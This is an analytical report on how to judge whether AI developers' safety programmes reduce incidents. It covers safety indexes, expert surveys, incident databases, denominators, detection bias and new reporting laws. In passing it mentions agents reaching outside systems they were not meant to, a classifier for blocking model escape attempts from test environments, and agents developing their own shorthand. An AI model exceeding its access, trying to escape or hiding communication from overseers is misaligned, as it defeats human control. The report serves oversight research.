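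For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and weights they chose themselves. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The three failing companies and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect that. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, whose customers add their own safety controls.

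One of the index's six categories is the harm that companies' systems have already caused. An evaluator would need to remove that category before using the overall grade to predict incidents, because the grade is partly based on them.

Published policies are also a weak guide to practice. The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies behaved, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. An evaluator could compare the periods before and after such a change, but only if someone records when the company's practice changed.

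Test results would measure effort more directly. But developers rarely disclose their safety testing on common benchmarks that would let outsiders compare them, according to Stanford University's annual AI report, quoted by AI News. Companies are also publishing less overall. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100.

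### What experts expect to work

Anyone building an index has to decide how much each safety measure counts, and the main guide so far is expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreeing, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70% to 86%, and outside audits before release got 62% to 87%.

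These percentages show how many experts agreed, not how much harm a measure would prevent. If everyone agreed that a measure would effectively prevent a tenth of incidents, it would score 100%. The survey also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions make sense for deciding what to require, but they exclude the problem with Responsible Care, whose members could join without changing much. Outside auditors, whom the experts rated highly, had no detectable effect on accidents in Responsible Care.

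The sample was narrow as well. A quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and only six of the 76 worked in industry. The researchers had picked the 27 measures partly because they seemed likely to work, so high ratings are unsurprising. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, so the survey and the index are not fully independent. A larger survey two years later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked 272 experts what could go wrong and who should take responsibility, but not which measures work.

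### Counting incidents

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents gather cases differently. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions, which its editors filter, and most of its top contributors come from civil society (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles and classifies them automatically.

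The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's own round-ups suggest that the rise has continued. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026. These numbers count cases by when editors added them, which may be long after they happened. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database also continues to revise its totals for past years.

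The OECD's monthly counts are about ten times those of the AI Incident Database, which averaged 30 a month in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's count peaked at 435 a month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged above 300. One reason for the gap is that the OECD's monitor also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. OECD software classed one article as a hazard because it discussed possible misuse for espionage and disinformation, although it reported no harm. Another entry, from September 2026, concerns a study in which AI agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand. Neither would be an incident or a near miss under this report's definitions.

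Both collections miss incidents that never become public. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires them to report only the most serious cases. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. To study a safety programme, an evaluator would need to know which model was involved and which safeguards were running at the time.

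### Incidents per what?

Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms can double because systems fail more often, because people detect or report more failures, or because people use AI twice as much. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a denominator, the number of occasions when harm could have occurred.

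The 362 incidents in 2025 were 55% more than the year before. If use of AI grew by 30% that year, incidents per use rose by about 20%, but if use doubled, incidents per use fell by 22%. Nobody outside the companies knows which growth figure is closer to the truth. OECD (2025) reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

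Santoro regards self-driving cars as the exception, because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles. In a hospital, the denominator could be the number of AI outputs, recommendations a doctor responds to, or patient visits in which AI played some part. One visit can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harm may look hundreds of times rarer per output than per visit.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented developers, one with mostly chatbot users and the other with mostly agents that work for hours at a time:

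| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 20 | 10 |
| Users | 100 million | 20 million |
| Hours worked by agents | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 2.0 | 0.5 |

One developer can be safer per user while another is safer per agent hour. If chatbots and agents cause different kinds of incident, the fairest comparison would count each kind separately, dividing chatbot incidents by users and agent incidents by agent hours. Developers already have the usage figures, since they charge many customers by use.

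### The companies that look hardest

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed incidents in which their agents had reached outside systems. Internal reviews uncovered some of these incidents, so a company that never searched its records would have had less to disclose, and its systems would have looked safer.

This is *detection bias*, the error that arises when some groups look for an outcome more thoroughly than others. It can make successful safety work look harmful. Suppose a developer installs a monitor that halves its incidents and also makes the remaining ones much easier to find:

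| | Before the monitor | After the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Share that the developer discovers | 20% | 80% |
| Incidents on record | 8 | 16 |

The monitor prevented 20 incidents, but the record shows 8 more. Anthropic's classifier for blocking escape attempts could have a similar effect. It should reduce successful escapes from test environments, but it will also log attempts that nobody would have noticed before.

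Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Openness raises a company's grade from the Future of Life Institute, which gives credit for sharing information, but it also lengthens the company's list of known incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades in July 2026, and both had widely reported agent incidents that summer. The likelier explanation is that these companies build some of the most capable agents, watch them more closely and disclose more of what they find, although a simple comparison would suggest that safety programmes cause incidents. The OSHA programme had the opposite problem, because its members had a reason to record fewer injuries.

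Evaluators can estimate how many incidents are missing if two groups search independently. Suppose a developer's own review finds 30 incidents and outside researchers find 20, and 12 are on both lists. The developer found 12 of the outsiders' 20, so it probably finds about 60% of all incidents, which puts the total at 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher than this estimate.

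Other industries already have estimates of the share of incidents that get reported. Wei and Heim cite one that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, with at least ten systems contributing reports besides the main one. Without a similar figure for each AI developer, an evaluator can't tell whether a company with few reported incidents is safe or fails to notice its incidents.

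### Few companies and moving policies

Even with better records, there would be very few companies to compare. Suppose an evaluator had reliable incident rates for the nine companies graded in the index and found a correlation of −0.5, meaning that companies with better grades tended to have fewer incidents. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to +0.25, so the data would be compatible with anything from a very strong negative correlation to a weak positive one.

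Companies without a safety programme are also hard to find, since all 16 companies in the White House study had made the same promises. So an evaluator can mostly only compare companies that do more safety work with companies that do less.

Policies also change faster than anyone grades them. The index used evidence up to 3 June 2026, and by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. The July grade might therefore cover neither the rules nor the model involved in a September incident. An evaluator could still calculate bounds and E-values, but with so few companies and such incomplete records, the bounds would probably be too wide to be useful.

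### A test of governance on 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to find out whether the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (GDPR) and a voluntary governance framework from the American standards agency NIST work in practice. From 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, they selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams and impersonation. Software searched the reports on each incident for words suggesting, for example, that someone had monitored the system, notified the authorities or withdrawn the product.

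The paper's main finding is that the software found compliance with the AI Act's requirement to monitor systems after release far more often when internal monitoring had detected the incident. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The software found at least partial compliance in 21 of those 24 (87.5%), compared with 24 of the 456 that outsiders discovered (5.3%). Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be the most effective step available to companies and regulators.

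But the scoring creates part of the gap. The monitoring score depended partly on how the incident came to light, and a company that detects its own failure has by definition been monitoring. The paper's statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't detect this overlap between the two definitions.

The study also can't show whether the AI Act works, because the Act's monitoring duty for high-risk systems did not yet apply when these incidents happened. The study rated 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant because public reports gave no sign of a practice that the law did not yet require. GDPR had applied since 2018, but it covered only 219 of the incidents, and the software produced a conclusive result for about 17 of those. The paper's claim that binding rules seem to outperform voluntary ones therefore has little support. The voluntary NIST framework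 scored best, mainly because the software credited companies for withdrawing a product after the harm had happened.

The most serious problem is that the sample contains only systems that had an incident. Internal monitoring detected 5% of the cases. Suppose, for simplicity, that these were the only incidents at monitored systems. If 20% of all deployed systems were monitored, a monitored system would be about one fifth as likely as an unmonitored one to have a recorded incident. If only 2% were monitored, it would be 2.6 times as likely. The study has no figure for the share of deployed systems that were monitored, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents incidents.

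Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies resolve privately. Their data do support the narrower conclusions that outsiders bring most publicly known incidents to light and that public reports rarely describe the safeguards in place. These findings are useful for designing a reporting system, but they don't show how much harm was averted.

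### What new laws would add

Several governments have begun to require reports that could fill some of these gaps. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the corrective action, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. In late 2025, the institute found no public information about frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though the companies may have had internal ones.

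Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will probably start reporting later than planned. Santoro expected them to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that a new EU law had postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News and Mondaq, and developers must register from November 2026. Illinois requires audits from 2028.

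| Law | Status in October 2026 | What it could give an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Dated reports with causes and corrective action |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Reports from companies that use AI in sensitive areas |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | Reports of the gravest incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Further reports and a register of developers |
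| Illinois's audit requirement | From 2028 | An outside check on developers |

Dated reports would let an evaluator compare a developer's incidents before and after a policy change. The comparison is most convincing when the policy changes partway through a model's life. If one model has 30 incidents in 10 million agent hours before a new safeguard and 20 in the next 10 million, the drop can't come from a better model. It could still come from more cautious customers, or from attackers moving to another company. If several developers adopted the same safeguard at different times, the evaluator could use difference-in-differences.

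Comparing incidents before and after a reporting law takes effect is much less useful. There are no comparable reports from before the law, and a rise in recorded incidents afterwards would mostly show that companies had begun reporting them.

Another approach is to compare developers just above and just below a legal size threshold. Under Senate Bill 53, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, but smaller ones that train equally powerful models must also report incidents. This is unusually helpful, because incidents should be recorded on both sides of the threshold. If the law required reports only above it, developers below it would seem to have no incidents. But very few companies train such models on less than $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn many times that amount, so there may be hardly any developers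 near the threshold to compare.

The law's high reporting threshold limits both comparisons. Detecting even a halving in the incident rate takes dozens of incidents, and perhaps no developer will have that many critical safety incidents. California's yearly public summaries will also be anonymous and combine all developers' reports, so only officials could link an incident to a company's policies.

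Penalties may also affect what companies report. Wei and Heim found that other industries rarely use one system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of fines discourages reports. The United States has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. A similar channel for AI could collect reports of near misses, which are more common than serious incidents and would give an evaluator more events to count.

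None of the reporting efforts that Santoro reviewed had solved the denominator problem. Regulators could largely solve it for the biggest developers by requiring regular figures on how much people use each model, and incident reports that state the model, the safeguards in use and how the company discovered the incident. Auditors could check the usage figures. If the law gave them enough access, they could also use the same method to search a random sample of each developer's logs and estimate how many incidents each company had missed.
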